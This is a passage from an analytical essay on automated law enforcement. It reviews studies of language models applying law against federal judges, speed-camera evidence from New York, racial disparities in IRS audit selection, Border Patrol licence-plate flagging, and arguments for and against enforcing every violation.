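| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
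| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only a few months before GPT-5, so any conclusion from tests in early 2025 that models could not apply the law was soon out of date. But the test was narrow. GPT-5's perfect score covers eight versions of one case, and there were 61 judges, an average of fewer than eight per version.

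The "correct" answer is less certain under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran acknowledge that judges who departed from that answer may have been using the freedom a standard gives them. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of using a rule instead of a standard. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French trade-press report, Klerman and Spamann concede that the two states' doctrines differ in content as well as form, so judges may have preferred one outcome. Commenters on Hacker News said that federal judges leave technical questions like this to their clerks, and that GPT-5 might have seen the original study in training.

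Even with these reservations, the result suggests that good models do well at applying a settled doctrine to clear facts, which is the kind of case Hart placed in the core.

### Consistency across wordings

Studies of consistency seem to conflict because the researchers varied different things. Some gave a model the same case repeatedly and found it steadier than people. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, collected about 50,000 decisions from three models, laypeople and legal professionals, and the models' decisions varied far less than the humans'. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested chose criminal sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The study treats closeness to the average as a minimal test of accuracy, since nobody knows the correct sentence. Closeness is better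 evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because the average itself may be too harsh or too lenient.

Other researchers changed the question and found the models' answers much less consistent. Jonathan Choi reports in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that answers about the meaning of legal terms depended heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer from its output. He also found that training a raw model to be an assistant can move its answers away from ordinary usage. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues similarly found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

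These findings are compatible with GPT-5's perfect score because the accident case had an answer that a model could work out from the doctrine. Choi and Purushothama's group studied ordinary meaning, where often no doctrine settles the answer. Wording probably matters most where the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, which is also where people would disagree.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, is more optimistic. He used language models to repeat three published studies of lay judgment, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, and the models reproduced some surprising human patterns. Like people, they judged carelessness more by what others usually do than by weighing costs and benefits, which textbooks put first. Arbel suggests that models might become a kind of dictionary for what people find reasonable. But a fine over one scooter depends on a single answer, which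 can be unreliable even if the model matches human patterns across thousands of decisions.

An agency can reduce the problem by always asking the AI the same question, but it can't control how people word their letters. Two mothers with equally sick children may describe the same drive to hospital very differently, and the one who writes better may get a better result. Human officials have this weakness too, but automated enforcement was supposed to treat identical cases identically.

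Consistency can also hide a bias. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people to answer 25 questions with a number, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half the people gave the number they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the number they thought ideal. The researchers asked each model for the reasonable number twenty times per question. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but were more uniform, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

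Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers tended to favour the government and corporations more than people's answers did, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. They call these findings preliminary. They also gave the models no context and told them not to reason, so a model with a full case file might do better. Favouring the government is still a concern because the government is a party to every fine it issues. Human officials lean in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out, but if one model decided every case, its lean towards the government would count against everyone who received a fine.

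### Sympathy and the letter of the law

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that Spamann and Lars Klöhn had previously used with 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, who paid less attention to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as did law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%.

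Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude wrote for them and they edited, the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner suspects the training data is the cause. Judges' published opinions give the official reasons for their decisions, and a model trained on them has no record of whatever else influenced the judge.

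Katz and Zamir had slightly more success in making GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash less rigid. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision, helped somewhat, but they remained far more rigid than people. The most important finding was that models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules, while people balanced the two. An agency therefore cannot count on such a model to strike that balance, and one sentence in the prompt could change the outcome of thousands of cases.

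Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. Their second experiment gives this view only limited support. In the accident case, sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges either, yet they departed from the law almost half the time. Some may have been avoiding an outcome they thought unjust. But Posner said in his lecture that some judges had made factual or legal mistakes, which are not a strength.

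### What automated enforcement needs

The AI must answer settled questions accurately, because most fines involve a clear rule and ordinary facts. It must also give the same answer when the same question is worded differently, or the proposal loses its main advantage over human officials.

If elected legislators are supposed to make the value choices, a system that overrides their statute because a driver is likeable takes one of those choices away from them. Whether anyone should be able to show mercy, and who, is a separate question. But applying a statute too rigidly can also distort it. The speeding statute excuses emergencies, so a system that reads "emergency" as narrowly as possible is not faithful to parliament when it fines the mother of the feverish child.

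Newer models will probably do at least as well on settled questions. The models named in the judging experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and two of the later ones had already reached the top of the scale. Newer models may also become less sensitive to wording. But Patel and colleagues, publishing in September 2026, still found the uniformity and the lean towards government across models from six developers. The legislature also never made a decision about toy cars, so better reasoning will not reveal one. An agency would have to repeat its tests with every new version. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the latest models, and enforcement agencies could use something similar.

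The proposal also needs a system that recognises marginal cases and passes them to a person, and a system can score highly on accuracy or consistency without doing this. An agency could put each case to several models in several wordings and refer it to an official whenever the answers differ. That would catch some marginal cases, much as comparing models exposed the dispute over the EU's AI Act. It would miss cases where the models agree but people disagree, and the uniformity that Patel and colleagues found suggests there could be many.

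Surveys would help to find statutory words that people read differently. Patel and colleagues' survey took the average participant under seven minutes, and at the rate they paid, paying all 500 participants cost about $700. Public opinion does not settle what a statute means, and a court may already have answered a question on which the public is split. But a town about to fine children for riding scooters could afford to ask its residents whether a scooter is a vehicle, and could send the question back to the council if they disagreed with one another.

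## Detecting violations and choosing which to pursue

Once a town has decided whether a scooter is a vehicle, it still has to find the people who ride one through the park and choose which of them to fine. Agencies can automate this work by checking everyone, as a speed camera does with passing cars, or by selecting whom to check. Tax authorities do the latter because they can't examine every return closely, so they use models to pick a small share of taxpayers to audit. Somebody has to decide where to look in both cases, but this is easier to overlook with cameras because they check every car that passes.

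### Speed cameras in New York

In New York the state legislature has made several of these decisions itself. A 2013 state law let New York City try cameras in 20 school speed zones, according to the *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2022 Report* (2022) from the city's transportation department (NYC DOT). The pilot grew to 140 zones the next year. In 2019 the state raised the number to 750 and set the hours, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Crashes then surged at night, and in 2022 the state let the city run the cameras around the clock, according to a later NYC DOT report. The city now has more than 2,200 cameras and permission to use them through 2030.

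The best evidence on whether the cameras work is *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), in which Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck used this slow rollout to compare the change in crashes at places that had just received a camera with the change over the same months at places without a new one. This removes trends that affected the whole city. Their data covered 2,000 cameras, 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets between 2014 and 2023. After a camera arrived, collisions fell by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5%, which added up to 30% fewer collisions and 16% fewer injuries over seven months.

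Other estimates are lower. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports a 14% reduction in crashes in a study of more than 1,800 New York cameras from 2019 to 2021. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, found an average reduction of 15% at camera sites in England. NYC DOT (2025) reports a 94% reduction in speeding at camera sites, but drivers can slow down for a camera and speed up again afterwards, so crashes are a better measure. The Rutgers-Newark School of Criminal Justice, where Beck works, notes that the New York collision data include only crashes reported to the police, and that cameras outside school zones might have different effects. A reduction of around 15% seems a safer assumption than 30%, and it is still a large benefit.

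Crash statistics cannot show how many of the tickets were wrong, because a camera can slow traffic even if it sometimes misreads a number plate. If one ticket in a thousand were wrong, the 18 million tickets would include 18,000 mistakes. The legislature already requires the city to report on the programme, and that report should include an independently checked error rate alongside the crash figures.

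Crash statistics also don't show who pays the fines. A camera does not record the driver's race, but its location determines whose cars pass it. Research on police stops suggests how much location can matter. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* covers ten US cities. In each city, between 56% and 76% of speeding stops took place in areas with 10% of the residents. When stops are this concentrated, a small change in where police patrol can produce a large racial disparity, and the group that fared worse varied from city to city. Placing cameras in only twenty zones could have the same effect. With 750 zones, the choice of any one street matters less, but a fair assessment would still need the fines broken down by neighbourhood and by where the drivers live.

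One argument for cameras is that they replace a roadside encounter with a letter. In a traffic stop, a police officer decides whom to pull over, how long to hold them and whether to search the car, and prejudice or violence can enter at any of these points. Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues note that many cities adopted cameras to make roads safer without expanding police contact. The argument is a good one for any stop that a camera replaces, but it depends on the police making fewer stops once the cameras are running, and they may not. In an article for Vital City, the researchers add that tickets fall steeply within a few months of a camera's installation, so a city that uses cameras to reduce encounters need not expect fines to stay high.

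### How a selection rule works

Tax authorities have to choose whom to audit because an audit takes staff time, whereas a camera reading takes almost none. A selection rule for audits needs an objective (what the agency wants to find), a prediction for each taxpayer, and a cut-off set by the number of audits the agency has the staff to do.

Suppose a tax office can carry out 1,000 audits, and its model has identified two groups of 1,000 suspicious returns each. The first group was filed by parents who claim a tax credit for a child. Each return has a 60% chance of containing an error, worth $1,500 on average. The second was filed by self-employed people, and each return has a 20% chance of containing an error, worth $10,000 on average. An audit would therefore recover an average of $900 from a parent (0.6 × $1,500) and $2,000 from a self-employed person (0.2 × $10,000).

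| Ranking | Who gets the audits | Errors found | Money recovered | Audits of people who made no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any error | 1,000 parents | 600 | $900,000 | 400 |
| Expected money recovered | 1,000 self-employed people | 200 | $2,000,000 | 800 |

Both rows use the same predictions. An office that ranks by money brings in more than twice as much as one that ranks by probability, but it bothers more innocent people.

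The cost of an audit can also change which returns an office chooses to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) calculated that among people who claim a credit for low-paid workers, the US tax authority spent about $370 on auditing a return with substantial business income and $23 on any other. At those costs, a budget of $23,000 pays for 1,000 audits of parents, which recover $900,000, or for 62 audits of self-employed people, which recover about $124,000. An office seeking the most revenue would therefore audit the parents if its budget were fixed, but the self-employed people if its number of audits were fixed.

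### Tax audits and race

The credit in that study is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the largest cash support programme for low-income households in the United States. Each year the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some of the people who claim it, mostly by post. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns in 2014, using rules and risk scores, without an examiner reviewing its choices.

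Elzayn and colleagues examined whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and records of some 780,000 audits. The IRS does not collect data on race, so they estimated the probability that each filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and immediate neighbourhood.

They then measured the gap in two ways. One method counts a filer with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black taxpayer. This blurs the groups and tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line through the audit rates at each probability and compares its two ends, 0% and 100%. It tends to overstate the gap, because people with more distinctively Black names may also differ in income or other ways that affect audits. The true figure should lie in between. The researchers checked this reasoning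 against about 2.5 million returns matched to North Carolina voter records, which include voters' self-reported race.

By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. By the second method, the ratio was 4.7.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but this explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. The IRS also audited Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts.

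The best-supported explanation was the IRS's objective. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who claim credits they are not entitled to. The IRS could instead have looked for the total tax that people failed to report from any source, including hidden income.

Testing this was difficult because ordinary audits reveal errors only among the people the IRS chose to audit. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers, almost line by line, to measure how accurate returns are. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits. They simulated auditing 1.45% of the EITC claimants in that sample, the real rate in 2014, with different objectives. Some simulations ranked people by the errors the random audits had found, which no agency could know in advance, and others ranked them by a model's predictions.

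| How the IRS would choose EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective reversed the disparity. The EITC claimants who owed the most were often business owners who had hidden enough income to appear poor enough for the credit, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of family structure, since the rules stop an unmarried partner from claiming the other partner's child even when the couple lives together and shares the costs. An agency that looks for overclaimed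 credits will find many of these families.

Ranking by probability instead of by dollars, the choice in the example with the parents, did not explain the racial gap. The type of error the IRS looked for mattered much more.

Prediction errors widened the gap. The difference in audit rates was 1.75 percentage points when the simulated model predicted overclaimed credits, but 1.08 points when the researchers ranked people by the credits they had actually overclaimed. Missing data may be one cause. The birth records the IRS uses to check a child's parents more often lacked the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns, which makes valid claims harder to confirm.

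The IRS had practical reasons for its choice. Targeting total underreporting instead would raise the share of selected EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the audits would cost nearly ten times as much. The extra tax detected would more than cover that cost, according to Elzayn and colleagues, but the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people at first because hiring and training examiners takes time.

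### What the tax authority did next

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) confirmed that its own research supported the general findings. It promised to substantially reduce audits by mail of the EITC and some other credits, and it adjusted how the risk score uses information about where children live. Auditing fewer EITC claimants narrows the gap across the whole population even if the selection among claimants stays just as lopsided.

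Two years later, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) checked on progress in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It found that the IRS had made the cuts, introduced a new scoring model and developed two machine-learning models to test. One examines business expenses, partly to follow up on Elzayn and colleagues' results. But the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. Its managers said they wanted to select people based solely on the risk of noncompliance, which doesn't address the question raised by the research of what kind of noncompliance to look for.

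How an agency measures success can also change whom it selects. The IRS tracks how many audits end without any change to the return, and a low number suggests it is picking the right people. But if someone doesn't answer the letter, the IRS generally rejects the claim, so the audit appears successful even if the claim was valid. According to an article in Financial Planning, this could steer selection towards people who are unlikely to reply, such as those who move often. GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's audit office, urged the IRS to consider additional measures of how well its automated selection works.

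Congress and the public may find it hard to keep track of such choices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, compared with 10 in August 2022. The IRS could leave 65 of them out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. Its internal inventory was also missing several AI tools that officials said would help build criminal cases.

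### Stopping drivers because of their routes

A speed reading of 58 km/h is evidence of the offence itself, and a tax audit checks a specific claim the taxpayer has made. The US Border Patrol selects vehicles on grounds much less closely connected to any offence. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation (Tau and Burke, 2025), describes a network of cameras that reads number plates across much of the United States. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to stop a flagged car, and the police look for a traffic violation that gives them a legal reason to do so.

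The Border Patrol chose its own criteria for suspicion. It has had people stopped for driving on back roads, using a rental car or making a short trip to the border region, all of which are legal. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly how its algorithm defines an odd route or a suspiciously short trip.

In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, pulled over Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico. The officer's stated reason was speeding, at 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone, but the Border Patrol had requested the stop. A search turned up no contraband. The officer arrested him anyway because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and the company's owner estimates the legal fees at $20,000.

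If the officer measured the speed correctly, he applied the speed limit exactly as written. But the limit did not determine who got stopped, because plenty of other drivers on that road were presumably doing 50 too. A Texas sheriff's deputy who made a similar stop said in a deposition that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". A traffic code that broad gives the police a legal reason to stop almost anyone, so who gets stopped depends mainly on whom they decide to follow.

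The deputy had stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had spent a night near the border on a business trip. Deputies kept him at the roadside for more than an hour and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," the deputy said afterwards. Schott's lawyers take him to mean that most such searches find nothing. Former officials disagree about how well the programme works. One agent claimed that 85% of his searches found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for, while an official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on number-plate patterns alone.

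Even an accurate algorithm can flag mostly innocent people if few drivers are smugglers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 drivers are smugglers, and an algorithm flags 90% of the smugglers and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 smugglers and 999 innocent drivers, so about eleven of every twelve flagged drivers would be innocent. The Border Patrol could show whether its own results are better by publishing how many flagged drivers it has stopped and what the searches found. To learn how many smugglers the algorithm misses, it would need to search some drivers at random, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random, but such searches would raise legal problems.

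US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that strict policies, federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers, and that it does not discuss operational details for national security reasons. A former official compared the algorithm to the hunches that agents have always developed from experience. The comparison is partly fair, but an agent with a hunch can follow only the cars he sees, while this system monitors millions of drivers, most of whom don't know their route could count against them.

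Laperruque (2026) argues in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that such systems are replacing evidence of wrongdoing. He cites stops based on driving patterns in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin, and a Department of Homeland Security unit that flags people for their "financial activity patterns". He also describes an immigration officer who testified that a raid relied on a lead from a program called ELITE, and that he did not know what data the lead came from. The law professor Andrew Ferguson says in The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* that investigators used to work from evidence towards a suspect, but AI gives them a suspect first and leaves them to work backwards. A person who checks a flag before acting on it may catch some errors, but the system has still chosen whom to investigate.

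Congress helped pay for the plate readers but did not choose which travel patterns the system looks for. In its budget request for 2024, the agency told Congress only that the system helps identify "travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". After the investigation appeared, Senator Ed Markey had to write to the agency to ask how it used the readers, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

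### Technical question or policy choice

Elzayn and colleagues describe audit selection as partly prediction and partly policy, and the same division applies to cameras and vehicle stops. Data can show which returns probably contain an overclaimed credit or which streets have the most crashes, but not whether $5,000 in overclaimed credits deserves more attention than $5,000 in hidden business income, or how many innocent drivers the police may stop to find one smuggler. The objective of a selection rule and the number of wrongly selected people an agency accepts are therefore policy choices. Technical work can also raise policy questions, as the missing fathers' records did, because someone has to decide whether a more even result is worth the expense of better data.

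Legislatures can make these choices, as New York's did when it decided how many school zones could have cameras and at what hours. Agencies often object that publishing a selection rule would help people evade it, and this is a good reason to keep the details secret. The IRS does not have to reveal which entries on a return make it suspicious. But a law could require it to look for the largest amounts of unpaid tax without helping tax evaders much.

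Legislators cannot revise a statute each time smugglers change their route, but they can set the objective and leave such adjustments to the agency. If they don't set the objective, someone else will have to, just as someone else has to decide how far over the limit a driver can go before a speed camera issues a ticket.

Elected politicians may choose badly. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement. Voters could at least hold both parties to account for it. In 2022, after Congress gave the IRS billions in new funding, the Treasury secretary ordered the agency not to use the money to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. Any voter can understand that selection rule, and Congress could have written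 it into the funding law.

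## What happens when a law is enforced every time

Tax offices and patrol officers choose whom to pursue because they can't pursue everyone. A machine that detects a violation and posts the fine for a few cents removes that limit. An agency could then move to full enforcement (some writers call it perfect enforcement), which means detecting and penalising every violation, or nearly every one. This would make the law much harsher without any vote in the legislature.

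### The same fine, a hundred times harsher

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker published the standard way of measuring this change. In his model, a person thinking of breaking the law compares the gain with the expected penalty, which in the simplest version is the probability of punishment multiplied by the fine.

Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch 1% of violations. The expected penalty is 0.01 × $200, or $2 per violation. If cameras catch every violation, the expected penalty rises to $200, making the law a hundred times as severe without any change to its text. The table shows the same calculation for someone who speeds 100 times a year.

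| Chance of a fine | Fine | Expected penalty per violation | Average cost of 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $2 | $200 |
| 10% | $200 | $20 | $2,000 |
| 100% | $200 | $200 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $2 | $2 | $200 |

To keep the law as harsh as it was under the old patrols, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2, as in the bottom row. Drivers would pay the same on average as before but share the cost more evenly. With a 1% chance of a fine for each violation, about 37% of these drivers would pay nothing all year, while about 8% would pay $600 or more. With certain detection and a $2 fine, each would pay $200.

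Drivers who know that a camera always catches them will slow down, so hardly anyone would pay $20,000 in fines. But a driver who commits 100 violations a year would have to cut that to one to pay no more than before.

Becker's model also helps explain why a law might combine a large fine with rare detection. Catching people costs much more than collecting a bigger fine, so a government that is short of police can get the same deterrence by raising the fine. Cheap detection removes this reason for the large fine, but the fine stays in the statute until somebody amends it. The old expected penalty of $2 may also be wrong. If each violation imposes $40 worth of risk on other people, $2 was too low and the new expected penalty is too high.

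### What legislators expected

American law contains thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and it has always depended on enforcement discretion, an official's lawful freedom to decide whether, against whom and how severely to enforce a law. Rozenshtein therefore warns that full enforcement would depart from what Congress intended, because penalties meant for serious cases would also apply to every minor one.

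His main example is immigration. A president could direct the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each person. The department would no longer set priorities, and its officers would carry out millions of the system's instructions.

The claim about intent is more plausible for some laws than for others. Legislators who set speed limits know that the police ignore small violations, but nobody who voted for a murder statute expected the police to overlook most murders. Legislators rarely put such expectations on record, so their budgets are probably better evidence. A legislature that pays for enough patrols to catch one speeder in a hundred has in effect voted on both numbers in Becker's formula, the fine and the probability of being caught, and automation changes the probability without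 another vote.

A supporter of full enforcement can reply that an unspoken expectation is not law. If legislators wanted the police to ignore drivers at 53 km/h, they could have set the limit at 53 or written a tolerance into the statute.

### Faithful execution and *Heckler v. Chaney*

The US Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The full-enforcement president whom Rozenshtein imagines could argue that this clause permits enforcing every law, because doing so is merely being thorough. The president could also make the bolder argument that the clause requires it, because officials let people go when they lacked the resources to pursue them, and have no excuse once they have those resources.

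The bolder version conflicts with *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Prisoners facing lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for executions, a purpose it had never approved. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress can overcome this presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into a statute. The Court left open what would happen if an agency adopted a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it abandoned its legal duties.

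Scarce resources were only one of the Court's reasons. An agency also has to consider whether it is likely to win and whether a case fits its wider policies. And when it declines to act, it does not use the state's coercive power against anyone. These reasons would remain even if detecting violations took no resources, so easier detection alone does not oblige an agency to enforce a law every time.

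But *Heckler* is a much weaker argument against the cautious version. It protects officials who decline to enforce a law, but it doesn't help a driver whom the state pursues for going 51 in a 50 zone. A statute that allows a fine for each violation seems to allow a fine for all of them, unless some other legal limit applies. Congress could pass a bill reducing the penalty, but the president could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. A president who prefers full enforcement therefore has an advantage over a Congress that never voted for it.

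### Keeping enforcement inefficient on purpose

Hartzog and colleagues propose that anyone who automates one part of law enforcement should deliberately keep or add inefficiency in another. If cameras detect the violations, for example, people should decide which ones deserve a ticket. In their experiment with programmers and a commuter's car, an unrestrained system could have given a typical driver more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route where there were never more than two police cars and often none.

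Governments can slow automated enforcement in several ways. They can have a person check the system's output, as in Modesto, California, where police officer Steve Silva reviewed about 40 suspected red-light violations each morning and rejected around 20% of them. Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer is present, sees the violation and personally issues the ticket on the spot. Governments can also limit automated enforcement by law, much as they require the police to get authorisation for a wiretap, or tolerate countermeasures such as masks that defeat facial recognition.

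The main difficulty is settling which violations go unpunished and who decides. Hartzog and colleagues ask how many violations a system should forgive and on what principle. They hope that preserving inefficiency will avoid the need to fix a principle in advance. But an inefficient system still punishes some people and spares others. Silva rejected cases where he couldn't identify the driver, where a large vehicle blocked the view or where the violation was too close to call. He was mostly screening out weak evidence, and a clear photograph of a trivial violation could still have led to a ticket. Countermeasures spare people who plan to avoid detection, so they would help a habitual speeder who hides his number plate more than a mother rushing her child to hospital.

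Iowa City's rule gives the choice back to the officer at the roadside, so any prejudice that officer has can affect it. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

A lottery would at least remove the prejudice. The system could pick one violation in every hundred at random, fine that driver $200 and delete the other 99 records. But this would be the same as the first row of the table, except that a computer would replace the patrol car, and the legislature could impose the same average fine by charging $2 for every violation.

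If the aim is to spare minor violations, somebody has to define "minor". Legislators can do this openly by writing a tolerance, a first warning or a monthly cap on fines into the statute. These rules would miss some deserving cases, since leniency often depends on facts nobody foresaw, but voters could read them and object. When escaping a fine depends on a slow review process, whoever designed that process chooses who is spared.

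### Law-breaking and changes in the law

Even a legislature willing to accept full enforcement might have good reason to avoid it. In *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?*, Thomas argues that the state has a general duty not to enforce its laws as fully as it can, even if the laws are just and it has the money. He thinks such enforcement would waste resources, oppress people, weaken their better reasons for obeying, slow moral progress, deepen existing inequalities, and insult citizens by treating them all as would-be criminals.

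Automation weakens the argument about waste, because a camera or a meter can check one more person at almost no cost. The strength of the argument about oppression depends on how the law is enforced. Thomas cites a Los Angeles police programme that contacted its targets more than thirty times a week, directly or through friends and family, which is far more intrusive than a letter about a speeding ticket.

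Thomas's argument about moral progress is especially relevant to a scheme that relies on elected lawmakers, because it concerns how a society finds out that a law is wrong. In 1969, only 12% of Americans supported legalising marijuana, and by 2017 more than half did. Thomas thinks weak enforcement probably contributed to this change, since people could try the drug and judge its dangers for themselves. He similarly argues that as enforcement of sodomy laws declined, gay couples could more easily live together openly, and their neighbours' attitudes changed. Full enforcement would probably have kept many of these couples hidden.

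Thomas recognises that weak enforcement did not benefit everyone equally. It gave college-educated white Americans room to experiment, since they could break the drug laws with little risk. Young Black men were convicted disproportionately, even though drug use does not vary much between racial groups.

Hartzog and colleagues fear that perfected surveillance and enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible. They mention Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who deliberately broke laws as a moral protest. Their concern is most convincing for technology that prevents the act itself, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver. A system that only punishes people afterwards is less of an obstacle to protesters like King, who, as Thomas notes, believed that anyone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. It could still wear down a long campaign, since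 protesters who are fined automatically every day may run out of money before they change anyone's mind. It would be most dangerous for people who rely on breaking an unjust law unnoticed.

Kolt expects the enforcement abilities of AI agents to both bolster and undermine legal institutions. Full enforcement could have mixed effects on court challenges too. It would create many more defendants who could ask a judge to strike down a bad law, but if each owes only $50, few will find it worth hiring a lawyer.

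### The case for enforcing everything

Weak enforcement can also protect a bad law from challenge. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 and almost never prosecuted anyone for it. In 1961 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the ban, largely because the plaintiffs faced no real threat of prosecution. Estelle Griswold then helped open a birth-control clinic in New Haven, and the police arrested her. Her arrest led to the 1965 case in which the Court struck down the ban for married couples.

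President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew of no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. If the state fined everybody who broke a pointless rule, many of them would complain to their representatives, who would have to repeal the rule, defend it in public or lower the penalty.

Legislators may prefer to avoid full enforcement. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes strict laws with weak enforcement as "optimal hypocrisy". The strict law satisfies activists, while the weak enforcement, which is harder to see, spares the larger number of voters with more moderate views. His favourite example is a Maryland highway with a 55 mph limit, where a driver who kept to 55 would risk being hit from behind. Such a legislature has enacted a value judgment it doesn't expect anyone to follow, and full enforcement would force it to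 choose a limit it was willing to defend.

Selective enforcement also lets officials decide who bears the burden of a law. In *Wayte v. United States*, one of the cases Rozenshtein cites alongside *Heckler*, the government prosecuted only a few of the several hundred thousand young men who had failed to register for a possible military draft. It chose them from those who had written to say they would not register and those whom others had reported. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1985. Men who kept quiet had little to fear, so selective enforcement was hardest on those who protested openly. Full enforcement would have treated both groups alike, and prosecuting hundreds of thousands of young men would probably have forced Congress to reconsider the law.

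Thomas concedes part of this argument. Police in Ferguson, Missouri, enforced jaywalking rules disproportionately against Black residents, and he notes that enforcing such a rule against everyone would end the complaint about selective treatment.

Thomas rejects the obvious compromise of having only a few important laws and enforcing them fully. He calls a society that does this Core City, and prefers Broad Society, which has many overlapping laws and enforces them with restraint. He argues that Core City would still need oppressive surveillance to catch every assault and theft. It would also lack some useful laws, such as a separate offence of domestic violence, which condemns the betrayal of trust as well as the assault. Broad Society could also respond faster to new technology, he adds, because it would have more laws to draw on.

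That last advantage has a drawback, though, because officials in Broad Society decide which of the many laws to use and when, much as Texas officers did with the traffic code when the Border Patrol wanted a car stopped. Thomas accepts that some people might reasonably combine Core City's short list of laws with Broad Society's restraint. He also admits that his duty is hard to apply to a single case and may be better suited to designing institutions. It could require a legislature not to build a system that issues every possible fine, even though it would not settle whether an official should cancel a particular one.

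### Fresno's water meters

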